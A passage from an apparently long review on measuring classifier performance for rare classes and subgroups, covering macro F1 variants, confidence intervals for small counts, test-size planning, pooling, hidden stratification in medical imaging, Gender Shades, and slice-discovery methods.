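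McDermott and colleagues are right that rarity alone is no reason to select models by precision-recall area, and Liu and colleagues are right that ROC area reveals little about false alarms. But precision-recall area reflects the false alarms a user will see only if positives are as rare in the test set as they will be in use. On a test set artificially balanced between the classes, precision is high for the same reason as in the first column of the tables above, and the area under the curve does not show how common false alarms will be in use.

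Neither the ROC area nor the precision-recall area shows whether a model's threshold still works on new data. Roberts, Hazan and colleagues (2023), in *The curious case of the test set AUROC*, point out that a ROC curve depends only on the order of the model's outputs. Suppose a hospital flags patients who score above 0.5, and a new scanner halves every score. The order of the patients stays the same, so both areas do too, but no score can now exceed 0.5 and the model flags nobody. Roberts and colleagues suggest setting the threshold on one dataset and reporting how much recall and specificity change when the same threshold is used on the next. This needs no new experiments because the outputs already exist.

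### Two formulas for macro F1

Opitz reviewed 42 papers on recent SemEval classification tasks and found that macro F1 was the most common measure. Only ten gave a formula for their measure, and about three-quarters gave no real reason for choosing it. The missing formulas are a problem because Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, had already found two different calculations under the same name.

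Averaged F1 is the mean of the F1 scores for each class. The F1 of averages is calculated from the mean precision and mean recall over all classes. In the two-class test with 1% positives, averaged F1 is 0.62 and the F1 of averages is 0.71.

Opitz and Burst prove that the second formula never gives a lower result than the first, and that the two agree only if precision equals recall in every class. The gap can come close to 0.5. In one of their examples, class a has 100 cases and class b has 10,100. The classifier labels all of class a correctly but also assigns 10,000 of the class b cases to a, so it gets 200 of 10,200 cases right. Class a has perfect recall and about 1% precision, while class b has perfect precision and about 1% recall. Each class has an F1 of 0.02, so the average F1 is also 0.02. But mean precision and recall are both about 0.5, so the second formula gives 0.50.

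The second formula lets high precision on one class make up for low precision on another, which defeats the purpose of a macro score. Opitz and Burst recommend the first, which seems clearly right for evaluating rare classes. Both are still used. The overview *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020) defines macro F1 by the second formula, while scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, computes the first. Opitz quotes one team that learned too late that its competition's organisers were using the other formula.

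### Classes with no test cases

A macro average needs a score for every class, but recall on a class with no test cases is zero divided by zero. The researcher Fabrizio Sebastiani noted in a query to the developers of scikit-learn that one could count such a recall as 1 or leave the class out, and that the two options give different results. Software authors have handled this case in different ways.

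By default, scikit-learn's *f1_score* averages over every class that occurs in the true labels or the model's predictions, and leaves out any other class without a warning. If the user explicitly lists a class that occurs in neither, it scores 0 and the program prints a warning, though a setting can change the score to 1 or exclude the class. The macro F1 in PyTorch's evaluation library leaves out classes with no true or predicted cases. The R package yardstick removes classes with undefined recall from the average and prints a warning.

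A class with no test cases can still enter the average recall if the model mistakenly predicts it. Suppose the ten cases of class C are removed from the three-class example, and the model still makes 36 errors on A and B, one of which is to label a case as C. With its default settings, scikit-learn's recall function then includes C with a recall of 0. The library's balanced accuracy function leaves C out, although the two functions are supposed to measure the same thing.

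| Treatment of class C | Macro recall |
|---|---|
| Ten test cases, three found | 69.3% |
| No test cases, class left out | 89.0% |
| No test cases, recall set to 0 | 59.3% |
| No test cases, recall set to 1 | 92.7% |

None of the last three figures estimates how well the model handles class C, because the test contains no information about that. The last two are still useful as limits. If the recalls on A and B are taken as known, the macro recall over all three classes must lie between 59.3% and 92.7%, whatever the true recall on C is. The mixture formula gives limits for accuracy in the same way. If A makes up 60% of cases and C makes up 20%, accuracy lies between 74.8% and 94.8%. An evaluator who reports these limits, or says that the average covers only A and B, gives readers more information than any of the software defaults does.

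### Should a measure ignore prevalence?

The best reason to use a measure that doesn't depend on prevalence is to compare results across datasets. If one hospital reports an MCC of 0.85 and another 0.36, the gap may come entirely from the different shares of sick patients in their test sets. Balanced accuracy would be the same at both hospitals if the model had the same recall and specificity at both. Opitz shows that any of the other measures can also be used for such comparisons if the evaluator first rescales the counts so that every class has the same size. He also suggests weighting the classes more equally when the class mix in use is unknown.

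A forecast of results in one place should use that place's mix of classes. A clinic where 1% of patients have the disease needs to know that five out of six alarms will be false, and a balanced accuracy of 92.5% doesn't show this. It is the accuracy expected if half the patients were sick, which may not be true of any clinic. Weighting the classes equally also implies that a class with ten cases a year matters as much as one with ten thousand, which may be sensible for a deadly disease but pointless for a rare type of spam.

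Ignoring prevalence also gives no protection against spectrum bias, which changes recall itself and balanced accuracy with it.

An evaluator can leave the choice of measure to readers by reporting several. Opitz recommends reporting accuracy and macro recall together and, where there are only a few classes, the recall on each class. If readers' data differ from the test set only in class mix, they can estimate accuracy on their own data by weighting each class's recall by its share there. They can't reuse precision this way, because it already depends on the test set's class shares. If a paper includes the full table of true against predicted classes, readers can calculate any of the measures above, including those the paper doesn't report.

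## How many examples of a rare class are enough?

In the three-class example, the 30% recall on class C comes from three correct answers in ten cases. The usual 95% interval, based on the standard error, is unreliable with so few cases. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 20,000 test sets at each of four sizes. The interval contained the true accuracy in only 92.5% of the test sets with 100 cases, and less often in smaller ones. If a model gets every case right or every case wrong, the interval has zero width.

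They recommend an interval that E. B. Wilson published in 1927. The usual method computes the standard error from the observed recall p. Wilson's interval contains every true recall r that lies within z standard errors of p, with the standard error computed from r itself:

|p − r| ≤ z √( r(1 − r) / n )

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic in r, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

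( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. The centre of the interval is the recall after adding about two correct and two wrong answers to the data, so it is closer to 50% than p is.

| Class | Correct | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 882 of 900 | 97.1% to 98.9% | 96.9% to 98.7% |
| B | 72 of 90 | 71.7% to 88.3% | 70.6% to 87.0% |
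| C | 3 of 10 | 1.6% to 58.4% | 10.8% to 60.3% |

The model's recall on class C could be anywhere from about 11% to 60%. Since class C's recall counts for a third of the macro recall, the macro recall could be anywhere from 63% to 79%, even if the other two recalls were known exactly.

Other formulas don't narrow the interval much. The "exact" Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 6.7% to 65.2%. It contains the true value at least 95% of the time, but it is usually wider than it needs to be. If all recall values are assumed equally likely before seeing the data, the Bayesian interval runs from 10.9% to 61.0%.

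Ten cases is not unusually few. Bowyer and colleagues point out that some of the 23 categories in FrontierMath, a set of about 300 hard mathematics problems, contain fewer than three problems.

### When the model makes no mistakes

Suppose a model gets all n cases of a class right. If its true error rate on that class is e, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − e)^n. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of e at which this chance falls to 5%:

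(1 − e)^n = 0.05, so e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a model makes no errors on n test examples of a class, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate for that class is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It comes from solving (1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05 for the error rate e, since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − e) is about −e when e is small. With 10 examples and no errors, the exact bound is 26%, while the rule gives 30% because the approximation is rough at this size. With 300 examples and no errors, the bound is 1%, and a single error raises it to about 1.6%.

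The bound assumes that the cases are drawn independently and at random from the class as it occurs in use. If this holds, the bound also applies to safety tests in which a language model gives no harmful answers.

### Planning a test

An evaluator can use the same formula to choose the size of a test. Showing that the error rate is below 5% requires 59 cases with no errors, and showing that it is below 1% requires 299. But a good model can fail a test that allows no errors. If its true error rate is 0.5%, half the permitted rate, it will pass the 299-case test only 22% of the time.

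If the aim is to measure recall rather than to pass or fail a model, the standard error formula gives the number of cases needed for an interval of w on either side:

n ≈ 1.96² × a(1 − a) / w²

If a model's recall on a class is near 80%, estimating it to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence requires about 62 test examples of that class, and estimating it to within five points requires about 246.

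A test against a required standard needs a different calculation. Hong, Lim and Bae (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, give a formula for showing that a score exceeds a required level θ₀ when the evaluator expects it to be θ₁. With a 5% risk of passing a model that is exactly at the required level, and an 80% chance of passing one that is as good as expected, it is:

n ≈ (1.645 + 0.84)² × V / (θ₁ − θ₀)²

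For recall on independent cases, V is θ₁(1 − θ₁). If the required recall is 80%, about 56 cases are enough when the model's true recall is 90%, and about 315 when it is 85%. Hong and colleagues simulated tests of the size given by their formula, with F1 as the score, and 80.2% of the tests succeeded, against a target of 80%.

These numbers all count cases of the rare class, not the whole test set. If the class makes up 1% of cases, an evaluator who samples at random must label about 30,000 cases to find 300 from the class on average, and about 33,000 to be 95% sure of finding at least 300. Labelling that many cases can be very expensive. Bowyer and colleagues cite an estimated cost of $2 million for CUAD, a collection of 510 contracts that law students labelled and lawyers reviewed. At that price, roughly $3,900 a document, labelling 30,000 cases would cost about $118 million, compared with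 about $1.2 million for 300.

Collecting rare cases on purpose is much cheaper, but the method of finding them can distort the result. In the extreme case, a developer who searches only the cases the model has flagged will find only the rare cases it got right, and will measure a recall of 100%.

A keyword search or a simple rule is safer, but it can still miss the harder cases. Suppose a search returns 5% of all cases, including 80% of the rare class. About one in six results belongs to the class, so finding each rare case takes about six labels. The remaining fifth of the class is among the other 95% of cases, where finding each one takes about 475 labels. An evaluator can label most of the search results and a small random sample of the rest, weighting the two parts by their known sampling rates. The estimate will have no systematic error, but it will be imprecise if the model does much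 worse on the cases that the search missed.

### The worst of many groups

Many evaluators report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever listed subgroup the model handles worst. When groups are small, the lowest score is partly a result of bad luck. Suppose there are 20 groups with 20 test cases each, and the model's true accuracy is 90% in every group. One particular group has a 13% chance of scoring 80% or lower. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is:

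1 − (1 − 0.133)^20 ≈ 94%

On average, the worst group in this example scores 76% and the gap between the best and worst groups is 24 points, even though the model's true accuracy is the same for every group. With 200 cases in each group, the worst would score about 86% on average. Worst-group results in benchmarks such as WILDS need the same caution when the groups are small.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that common summaries of the differences between groups are too high on average, including the gap between best and worst. For the variance between groups they derive the exact excess:

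expected variance of observed scores = variance of true accuracies + average squared standard error

In the example, the true accuracies have zero variance. The squared standard error is 0.9 × 0.1 / 20 = 0.0045, which makes the groups appear to differ with a standard deviation of 6.7 percentage points. Evaluators can correct for this by estimating the squared standard error and subtracting it from the observed variance. If they measure uncertainty by bootstrapping (drawing new samples from the data they already have), they add the same kind of noise again and have to subtract it twice.

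On a widely used income dataset, the uncorrected measures showed statistically significant differences between groups, but the corrected measure did not. The corrected result doesn't prove that the model served all groups equally well, since a real difference could go undetected in small groups.

Some evaluators drop small groups to avoid noisy scores, but Lum and colleagues object that this excludes people who may already be marginalised. In the income data, many combinations of race and ten-year age band contain only one person. A better response to a suspiciously low score is to collect new cases from that group and test the model on those alone. The new score is not selected for being low, so it gives a fair estimate of the model's performance on the group.

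### Choosing models on a handful of cases

Noise does more harm when developers use small groups to choose between models. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, trained image classifiers on data with a misleading cue and compared methods for correcting them. One task was to detect breast cancer in tissue images that differed in colour between two hospitals. In one version of the data, 98% of the healthy images came from one hospital and 98% of the cancer images from the other, so a model could usually get the answer from the colour.

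Delzer and Bender used 800 images to train models and a validation set of 200 to choose between them. The validation set had only two healthy images from the "cancer" hospital and two cancer images from the "healthy" one. The final test set had 1,700 images of each of the four combinations of hospital and diagnosis.

Before any correction, the model classified 99.0% of the validation images correctly, but only 55.3% of the test images. Much of that drop comes from the different mix of images, but the equally weighted average accuracy over the four groups also fell, from 75.0% to 55.3%. When a group has only two images, its accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and one image moves the four-group average by 12.5 points.

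Delzer and Bender then used this average to choose settings for the correction methods. For one method they examined closely, the validation scores were consistently too high, and choosing by them sometimes meant picking a worse model. In a hair-colour task, where the method had to be applied at one layer of the network, layer 1 had the best validation score but layer 6 did best in the test. On simple artificial images of squares, the same layer had the best score in both validation and testing, so two examples may be enough when the cases in a group are very alike.

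Picking the highest of many scores usually overstates a model's performance somewhat, and the overstatement is larger for tiny groups. If a group has only two images, a model that is right half the time on such images has a one in four chance of getting both right, so a search over dozens of settings will probably include some that score perfectly by luck.

Picking the highest score can also mislead a whole research field. In a competition to distinguish people with depression from healthy people using brain scans, 49 teams reached 60% to 65% accuracy on a large test set, but many smaller studies had reported 80% or more. *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression* investigated this gap by training one classifier and testing it, unchanged, on random samples of different sizes. The classifier's accuracy on a larger set was about 61%.

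| People in the test sample | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35% | 95% | 10 points |
| 100 | 51% | 79% | 4 points |

The classifier scored 70% or more in 30% of the samples of 20 people. The standard error formula predicts a spread of about 11 points at this sample size, close to the observed 10.

Small training sets did not have this effect. When the researchers trained on 20 people and tested on 300, no model scored above 69%. Low scores on small test sets are as likely as high ones, but researchers are less likely to publish them, so the published scores are too high on average. The classes in this study were balanced, but a rare class with 20 test cases has the same problem even if the whole test set has thousands.

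### Several cases from one patient

Several images of one patient, like Miller's grouped questions, provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases. With m images per patient and a correlation of ρ between the results on two images of the same patient, n images are worth this many independent ones:

effective count = n / ( 1 + (m − 1)ρ )

If 300 images come from 30 patients and ρ is 0.5, they provide about as much information as 55 independent images. If the model always gets either all or none of a patient's images right, they provide only as much as 30. In that case, getting all 300 right would be consistent with an error rate of up to nearly 10%, rather than the 1% for 300 independent images.

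Hong and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a model that used smartphone motion data to recognise six activities, such as walking and sitting. The final test used hundreds of readings from each of 25 people. The model's macro F1 was 0.774, and the researchers tested whether it exceeded an illustrative threshold of 0.755. Treating every reading as independent gave a standard error of 0.004, and the model passed easily. Allowing for the grouping of readings by person raised the standard error to 0.020, which left too little evidence to conclude that the model exceeded the threshold. This fivefold increase means that the readings provided only as much information as about one twenty-fifth as many independent readings.

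In simulations with 50 to 200 groups, 95% intervals that ignored strong grouping often contained the true value only 20% to 40% of the time. Intervals that accounted for the grouping contained it close to 95% of the time.

Corrections for grouped data need a fair number of groups, which a rare class may not have. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, Miller's recommended correction for grouped questions gave intervals that were too narrow when the test was small. Only a Bayesian model that included the grouping had the right coverage at every test size. An evaluator planning a test of a rare disease should therefore count patients with the disease rather than images, and adding patients will usually help more than adding images of the same patients.

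### Borrowing from other groups

When more cases aren't available, statisticians can combine a small group's result with results from other groups. This is called partial pooling. *PEBS* (2026), a paper about differences between human raters, gives the standard formula:

estimate = w × (group's own score) + (1 − w) × (pooled score)

w = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is the variance of the true scores between groups and V is the squared standard error of the group's own score. Lum and colleagues' subtraction is one way to estimate τ². A group with few cases has a large V, so its estimate moves most of the way towards the pooled score.

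Suppose the pooled accuracy is 90%, true accuracies vary between groups with a standard deviation of 5 points, and one group scores 70% on 20 cases. If V is 0.9 × 0.1 / 20, the weight on the group's own score is 0.36 and its estimated accuracy is 83%. With the same score on 200 cases, the weight would be 0.85 and the estimate 73%.

The method assumes that the groups resemble one another and that nothing known in advance sets this group apart. If so, the estimates are more accurate on average than the separate scores. Drug-trial researchers use similar methods to estimate effects in subgroups of patients. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) cites evidence from identical trials that these methods can predict results better than standard estimates.

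If the assumption is false, pooling can make a serious failure look minor. In the example with 20 cases, a group whose true accuracy is 70% would get an average estimate of about 83%.

*Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) used simulated school test results to compare a method that pools data heavily across groups with one that adapts how much each group borrows from the others. When the groups were alike, heavy pooling had an average error of 6.8 in groups with three or fewer students, compared with 19.3 for the adaptive method. When the groups differed, the adaptive method was more accurate in groups with more than ten students.

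Evaluators can also borrow only from groups that share a known property. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) fits a regression to the scores of groups defined by several attributes at once. The estimate for older women, for example, can draw on the results for other women and for older men. The regression also has a term for each combination of attributes, so a group's estimate can differ from the general pattern if the group's own data are strong enough. A group with very few cases rarely has data that strong, so its estimate may still miss an unusual failure specific to that combination.

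Pooling is therefore most useful for routine comparisons across many similar groups. It is a poor way to check a group already suspected of being handled badly by the model, because that suspicion is a reason to doubt that the group resembles the others. The group's own count and Wilson interval should appear beside any pooled estimate, so that readers can see how much of the estimate comes from other groups.

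## Can a good score for a class hide a group within it that fails?

Recall on a class is an average of the recalls on the kinds of case within it, weighted by each kind's share of the class, just as accuracy is an average of the recalls on the classes, weighted by each class's share of the test set.

In the three-class example, the model got 882 of the 900 class A cases right. All 18 errors could have fallen in one subgroup of 20 cases. The model's recall on that subgroup would then be 10%, but its recall on class A would still be 98%, and its accuracy and macro recall would not change. A larger sample of class A would narrow the interval around the 98% without revealing the subgroup's low recall.

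Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named this problem "hidden stratification" in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. It occurs when a class contains unlabelled subgroups on which a model performs very differently. It is a particular risk in medicine, where one label often covers several conditions that look different and call for different treatment.

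### Three collections of X-rays

The best-known case concerns pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, one of 14 conditions labelled in CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing an existing model's errors noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed were in patients without a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues then recorded whether each collapsed-lung image in the test set showed a drain, and 80% did. They made similar comparisons for hip fractures and limb X-rays.

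| Task | Measure | Overall | An easier group | A harder group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | ROC area | 0.87 | 0.94 (chest drain) | 0.77 (no chest drain) |
| Hip fracture | Recall | 98.1% | 100% (moderately displaced) | 90.0% (subtle) |
| Abnormal limb X-ray | ROC area | 0.91 | 0.98 (metal hardware) | 0.76 (degenerative joint disease) |

The patients without a drain matter most because nobody has treated them yet, and a collapsed lung can be fatal if untreated but is usually harmless once treated. A drain also shows that a doctor has already made the diagnosis, so the model did best on the patients who needed it least. Its precision was 90% on images with a drain and 60% on those without. A hospital that wanted to catch collapsed lungs its doctors had missed might buy the model because of its overall score of 0.87, but the relevant score would be the 0.77 for patients without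 a drain.

The hip fracture result is based on few cases. Only 38 of the 643 fractures were subtle, and the model missed about four of them. The Wilson interval for its recall on subtle fractures is wide, from about 76% to 96%, but still lies below the overall recall of 98.1%.

A failing group can be large, as the limb X-rays show. Degenerative joint disease made up 43% of the abnormal cases and metal hardware only 11%, yet the model did far better on the hardware, which is easy to see. The signs of joint disease are subtle, and only 60% of such cases were originally labeled abnormal. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues doubt that this failure would harm patients, since degenerative disease is rarely an urgent or unexpected finding.

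A gap in performance between groups does not show what caused it. In *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023) explain that a model may have seen too few training cases from a group, or the group's cases may be harder for any model. They cite a study of chest X-rays in which a model trained only on women still did worse on women than on men for some diseases, possibly because breast tissue obscures part of the image. When a group's cases are harder, more training data from that group won't close the gap, though better images might. Petersen and colleagues add that random errors in a group's test labels make the model look worse on that group than it is.

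### Three ways to look for a failing group

Worst-group accuracy requires a list of groups, so somebody has to find the groups first. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to do this.

An expert can list the subgroups in advance and label every test case by subgroup. The hip and limb results came from this method. It misses any group the expert doesn't think of, and new treatments or diseases can make the list out of date. Labelling every combination of diagnosis, age, severity and appearance is often impossible.

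An expert can also review the model's errors for patterns and then label only the groups that look suspicious. This takes less work and can reveal groups that nobody expected, as it did with the chest drains. But the reviewer has to notice the pattern, which is difficult when a rare group contributes only a few errors.

The third way is to let an algorithm sort the cases. Before a neural network classifies an image, it turns the image into a list of numbers called features. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues applied k-means clustering, which divides cases into k groups with similar features, to the test images of each class. They tried two to five clusters, ignored any with 100 images or fewer, and picked one cluster with many errors and one with few. They then checked whether the groups they already knew about were in different clusters.

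| Known group | Share of high-error cluster | Share of low-error cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Chest drain, among collapsed lungs | 17% | 84% |
| Metal hardware, among abnormal limbs | 29% | 26% |
| Degenerative disease, among abnormal limbs | 12% | 8% |

Clustering separated the drains well, and a radiologist comparing the two clusters would probably have spotted the difference. It barely separated the groups of limb X-rays. The minimum cluster size would also have prevented it from isolating the 38 subtle hip fractures.

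*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2022) gives a theoretical reason to expect clustering to work at least sometimes. A model's answer depends only on its features, so the model would do equally well on two subgroups with the same distribution of features. A gap in performance therefore means that the features differ, and a larger gap means a larger difference. This doesn't guarantee that a clustering algorithm will separate the subgroups correctly.

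Sohoni and colleagues found that ordinary clustering often missed small groups, even well-separated ones, so they built a method that looks for small clusters within larger ones. They used the lowest accuracy on any cluster to estimate the lowest accuracy on any true subgroup.

| Task | Overall accuracy | Worst cluster | Worst true subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land birds or water birds | 97.3% | 76.8% | 63.3% |
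| Blond or not blond | 95.7% | 56.7% | 40.3% |
| Digits below 5, or 5 and above | 98.2% | 92.3% | 93.9% |

In the first two tasks, accuracy on the worst cluster was low enough to reveal a problem, but it understated the failure by 13 to 16 points. One likely reason is that the clusters mixed different subgroups. In the hair-colour task, the worst subgroup was blond men, but the cluster that best matched them contained mostly other people, which would raise its accuracy. When the researchers instead clustered features from a general-purpose image model, the match improved greatly and the estimated accuracy fell to 33.9%, slightly too low. These features helped less on the other datasets, however, and an evaluator without subgroup labels wouldn't know which features to trust.

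### How often do automatic methods succeed?

Later methods use information about the model's errors to form the groups. In *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe one that converts images and phrases into the same kind of numerical code. It groups images with similar codes, true labels and predictions, then finds the phrase that best fits each group. They tested it in 1,235 settings with photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In each setting, they chose a subgroup in advance and used a real or simulated model that did badly on it. The methods under test had no information about which subgroup it was.

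Domino found the chosen subgroup in 36% of the settings, while earlier methods found it in at most 23%. On photographs, Domino's top-ranked phrase named the subgroup correctly in 35% to 41% of settings, depending on why the model failed. When the failure came from a misleading correlation, a baseline that sorted cases by true label and prediction did better than Domino's grouping method. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn, reasonably given these results, that such tools could give users a false sense of security.

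A method that looks for errors can also report failures that don't exist. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that is right on 90% of photographs of zebras with people. The method may return only the other 10%, and the user will conclude that the model always fails on such photographs. Measuring false discoveries requires knowing every group on which a model fails, which is not possible with ordinary photographs. Plumb and colleagues therefore generated images of simple shapes and trained models to fail on chosen combinations, such as a square together with a circle.

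In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues tested whether people draw correct conclusions from these tools. Fifteen computer science students looked at groups of photographs in which a model had often failed to detect an object, such as a train or a giraffe, and described where they thought the model was failing. The researchers then collected photographs that fitted each description and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on them was at least 20 points below its overall accuracy for that object.

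| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot, the method of Plumb and colleagues | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

Only Domino was significantly better than showing people random errors. The researchers could check only 136 of the 180 descriptions because they couldn't find enough photographs to match the rest. This may have excluded the rarest groups.

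Groups that looked convincing were no more likely to be real. When a description fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs shown, it was correct 60% of the time, about as often as descriptions based on the two methods overall. The three people who looked at each group all gave the same description for only a quarter of the groups. Johnson and colleagues conclude that users should treat each description as a hypothesis and test it on other cases that fit it, including ones the model got right.

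More recent work has improved the search, but these limits remain. *CB-SLICE* (2026) recovers known failing groups better than earlier methods, but it works only on models that first predict concepts people can understand and then base their answers on them. It also builds its groups entirely from errors, so the zebra problem applies and the size of any failure needs a separate check. *GH-ESD* (2025) extends the search to object detection, where a model may fail on one object in a crowded picture, and provides a benchmark of failing groups annotated by experts. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) has a person confirm whether particular examples belong to a suspected group.

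Methods that search a fixed test set can find only the groups it contains. *FailureAtlas* (2025) avoids this limit by writing new prompts for image-generation models and testing the models on them. This is harder to do for a medical classifier, because a developer can't create new patient data as easily as a new prompt.

### Gender Shades

Evaluators sometimes suspect which group a model fails on, but existing test sets contain too few examples of that group to check. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) faced this problem in *Gender Shades*, which examined commercial software that classified faces as male or female. Women with darker skin made up only 4.4% of the people in IJB-A, a US government benchmark, and 7.4% of those in Adience, another benchmark.

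Buolamwini and Gebru built a test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because their parliaments had many women and their populations differed widely in skin colour. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, using a standard six-point scale. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the test set, or about 270 people. Buolamwini and Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ in April and May 2017.

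| Error rate | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Separate results for gender and skin colour would have understated the problem. Face++ had an error rate of 21.3% for women and 16.5% for darker-skinned people, but 34.5% for darker-skinned women.

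The mix of people also had a large effect on the overall score. If each product had the same four error rates on a test set with IJB-A's proportions, its overall error rate would fall to about 2.2% for Microsoft, 3.3% for Face++ and 5.1% for IBM. (These are not forecasts of actual results on IJB-A, whose photographs vary more in pose and lighting.)

Differences between countries' photographs, such as worse portraits from the African parliaments, can't explain most of the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this with the South African portraits, which had consistent lighting and included people with a wide range of skin types. The error rates for darker-skinned women there were 23.8%, 36.0% and 33.1%, while no other group's exceeded 5.7%. The study doesn't establish that skin colour itself was the cause, since face shape or hairstyle might also have differed from the products' training data.

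*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) counts the study among audits that led to fairer systems, but the record of what vendors did is more mixed. According to *Saving Face* (2020), Microsoft and Amazon, which had also faced a public audit, released updated products after the results came out. Both companies' gaps between groups were smallest on gender classification, the task auditors had tested. This suggests the companies fixed what the audits measured and did less about other tasks, such as estimating age, although the gaps might have differed between tasks anyway.

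### Scores that follow the largest subgroup

The X-ray and face studies are individual cases, but Maxson, Corizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Performance Estimation Bias in Imbalanced Classification with Minority Subconcepts*, measured how closely a score follows the largest subgroup of a rare class across many datasets. They merged the rarer classes in multi-class datasets into a single minority class, so that they knew which subgroup each case belonged to. They then calculated balanced accuracy on the full test set, and again with the minority class limited to its largest or smallest subgroup.

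Across 48 datasets, the overall score had a correlation of 0.985 with the score for the largest subgroup and 0.789 with the score for the smallest. In a second collection of eight datasets, the correlations were 0.946 and 0.194, though eight datasets are too few to measure the lower one reliably. Part of the difference arises because the largest subgroup contributes the most cases to the overall score. The correlations show that the overall score is a poorer guide to performance on small subgroups, but not that performance on them is worse.

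In their worked example, the minority class has two subgroups. The model finds 95% of the cases in the larger subgroup, which makes up nine-tenths of the class, and 10% of the cases in the smaller one. Its recall on the class is 86.5%, but would be 52.5% if both subgroups counted equally. Across the 48 datasets, giving more weight to cases from smaller subgroups reduced the difference between the two correlations from 0.196 to 0.047. When the researchers used a second model to predict each test case's subgroup, the difference fell only to 0.129.

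The weighting raised some scores because the smaller subgroups were sometimes easier, as with the metal hardware in the limb X-rays. Maxson and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both the weighted and unweighted scores and investigating when they differ.

### Subgroups missing from the starting data

The way developers search for rare cases can also create hidden groups. In *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, Silcock and Löwe (2026) studied classifiers for hate speech against religious groups, using a collection of social media comments, 1.34% of which contained such speech. A developer would usually find the first examples with a keyword search, which favours some kinds of hate speech over others. To imitate an extreme case, they started with 50 hateful comments about Muslims and 50 other comments, leaving out hate speech about any other religion. They then trained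 the classifier in ten rounds, adding 100 newly labelled comments each time.

The result depended heavily on how the new comments were chosen. With the common strategy of labelling the comments about which the classifier is least certain, the final classifier found only 2% of the hate speech against the omitted groups, compared with 17% when the new comments were chosen at random. The classifier probably misclassified unfamiliar hate speech as harmless with high confidence, so those comments were rarely selected for labelling. Choosing comments unlike those already labelled raised recall on the omitted groups to 55%.

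F1 did not reflect these differences well. The strategy with 55% recall on the omitted groups had an F1 of 0.16, while another with 10% recall had an F1 of 0.12. Neither score was statistically significantly different from the best strategy's F1. On a second task, finding rare news articles, almost every strategy recovered the omitted group, so a biased start does not always matter.

Silcock and Löwe argue that a classifier can have a high F1 and still miss small subgroups. Their hate-speech experiment doesn't show this directly, because F1 was at most 0.18 with the biased start and the omitted groups made up more than half of the hateful test comments. But their claim follows from how F1 is calculated. If an omitted subgroup makes up 10% of a class, a classifier with 95% precision that finds none of the subgroup and 95% of the rest has a recall of 85.5% and an F1 of 0.90.

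The researchers could measure the failure only because their test set included the omitted groups and labelled them. A test set collected with the same keyword search would have hidden the failure.

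## Do benchmark scores hold on newly collected data?

Evaluators can check a test score by collecting new cases and running the same model on them. If they collect the new cases from the same source in the same way, the two scores should differ only by chance. If the new cases come from another hospital, camera or website, the difference shows how much the first score depended on the original conditions. Researchers have made both kinds of comparison, and the best-known studies found large drops in scores.

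### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

For much of the 2010s, researchers measured progress in computer vision by scores on ImageNet. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that the error rate in the annual ImageNet competition fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. But developers had tuned and compared their models on the same images for years, so some of this progress might have been specific to those images.

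Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested whether benchmark scores hold on new data by rebuilding the test sets of ImageNet and CIFAR-10 following the original procedures. They had first described their new CIFAR-10 set in 2018. To build it, they traced every CIFAR-10 image back to its search term in the larger collection it came from, and looked for unused images under the 25 most common terms in each class. One researcher took the role of the original student labellers, studying the existing images for each term and then picking new ones under the same written instructions. A second reviewed about 9,000 candidates and discarded unclear ones. The team then drew about 2,000 images in the original proportions of search terms, leaving out near-duplicates of old images, and ran no models on the new images until the set was finished.

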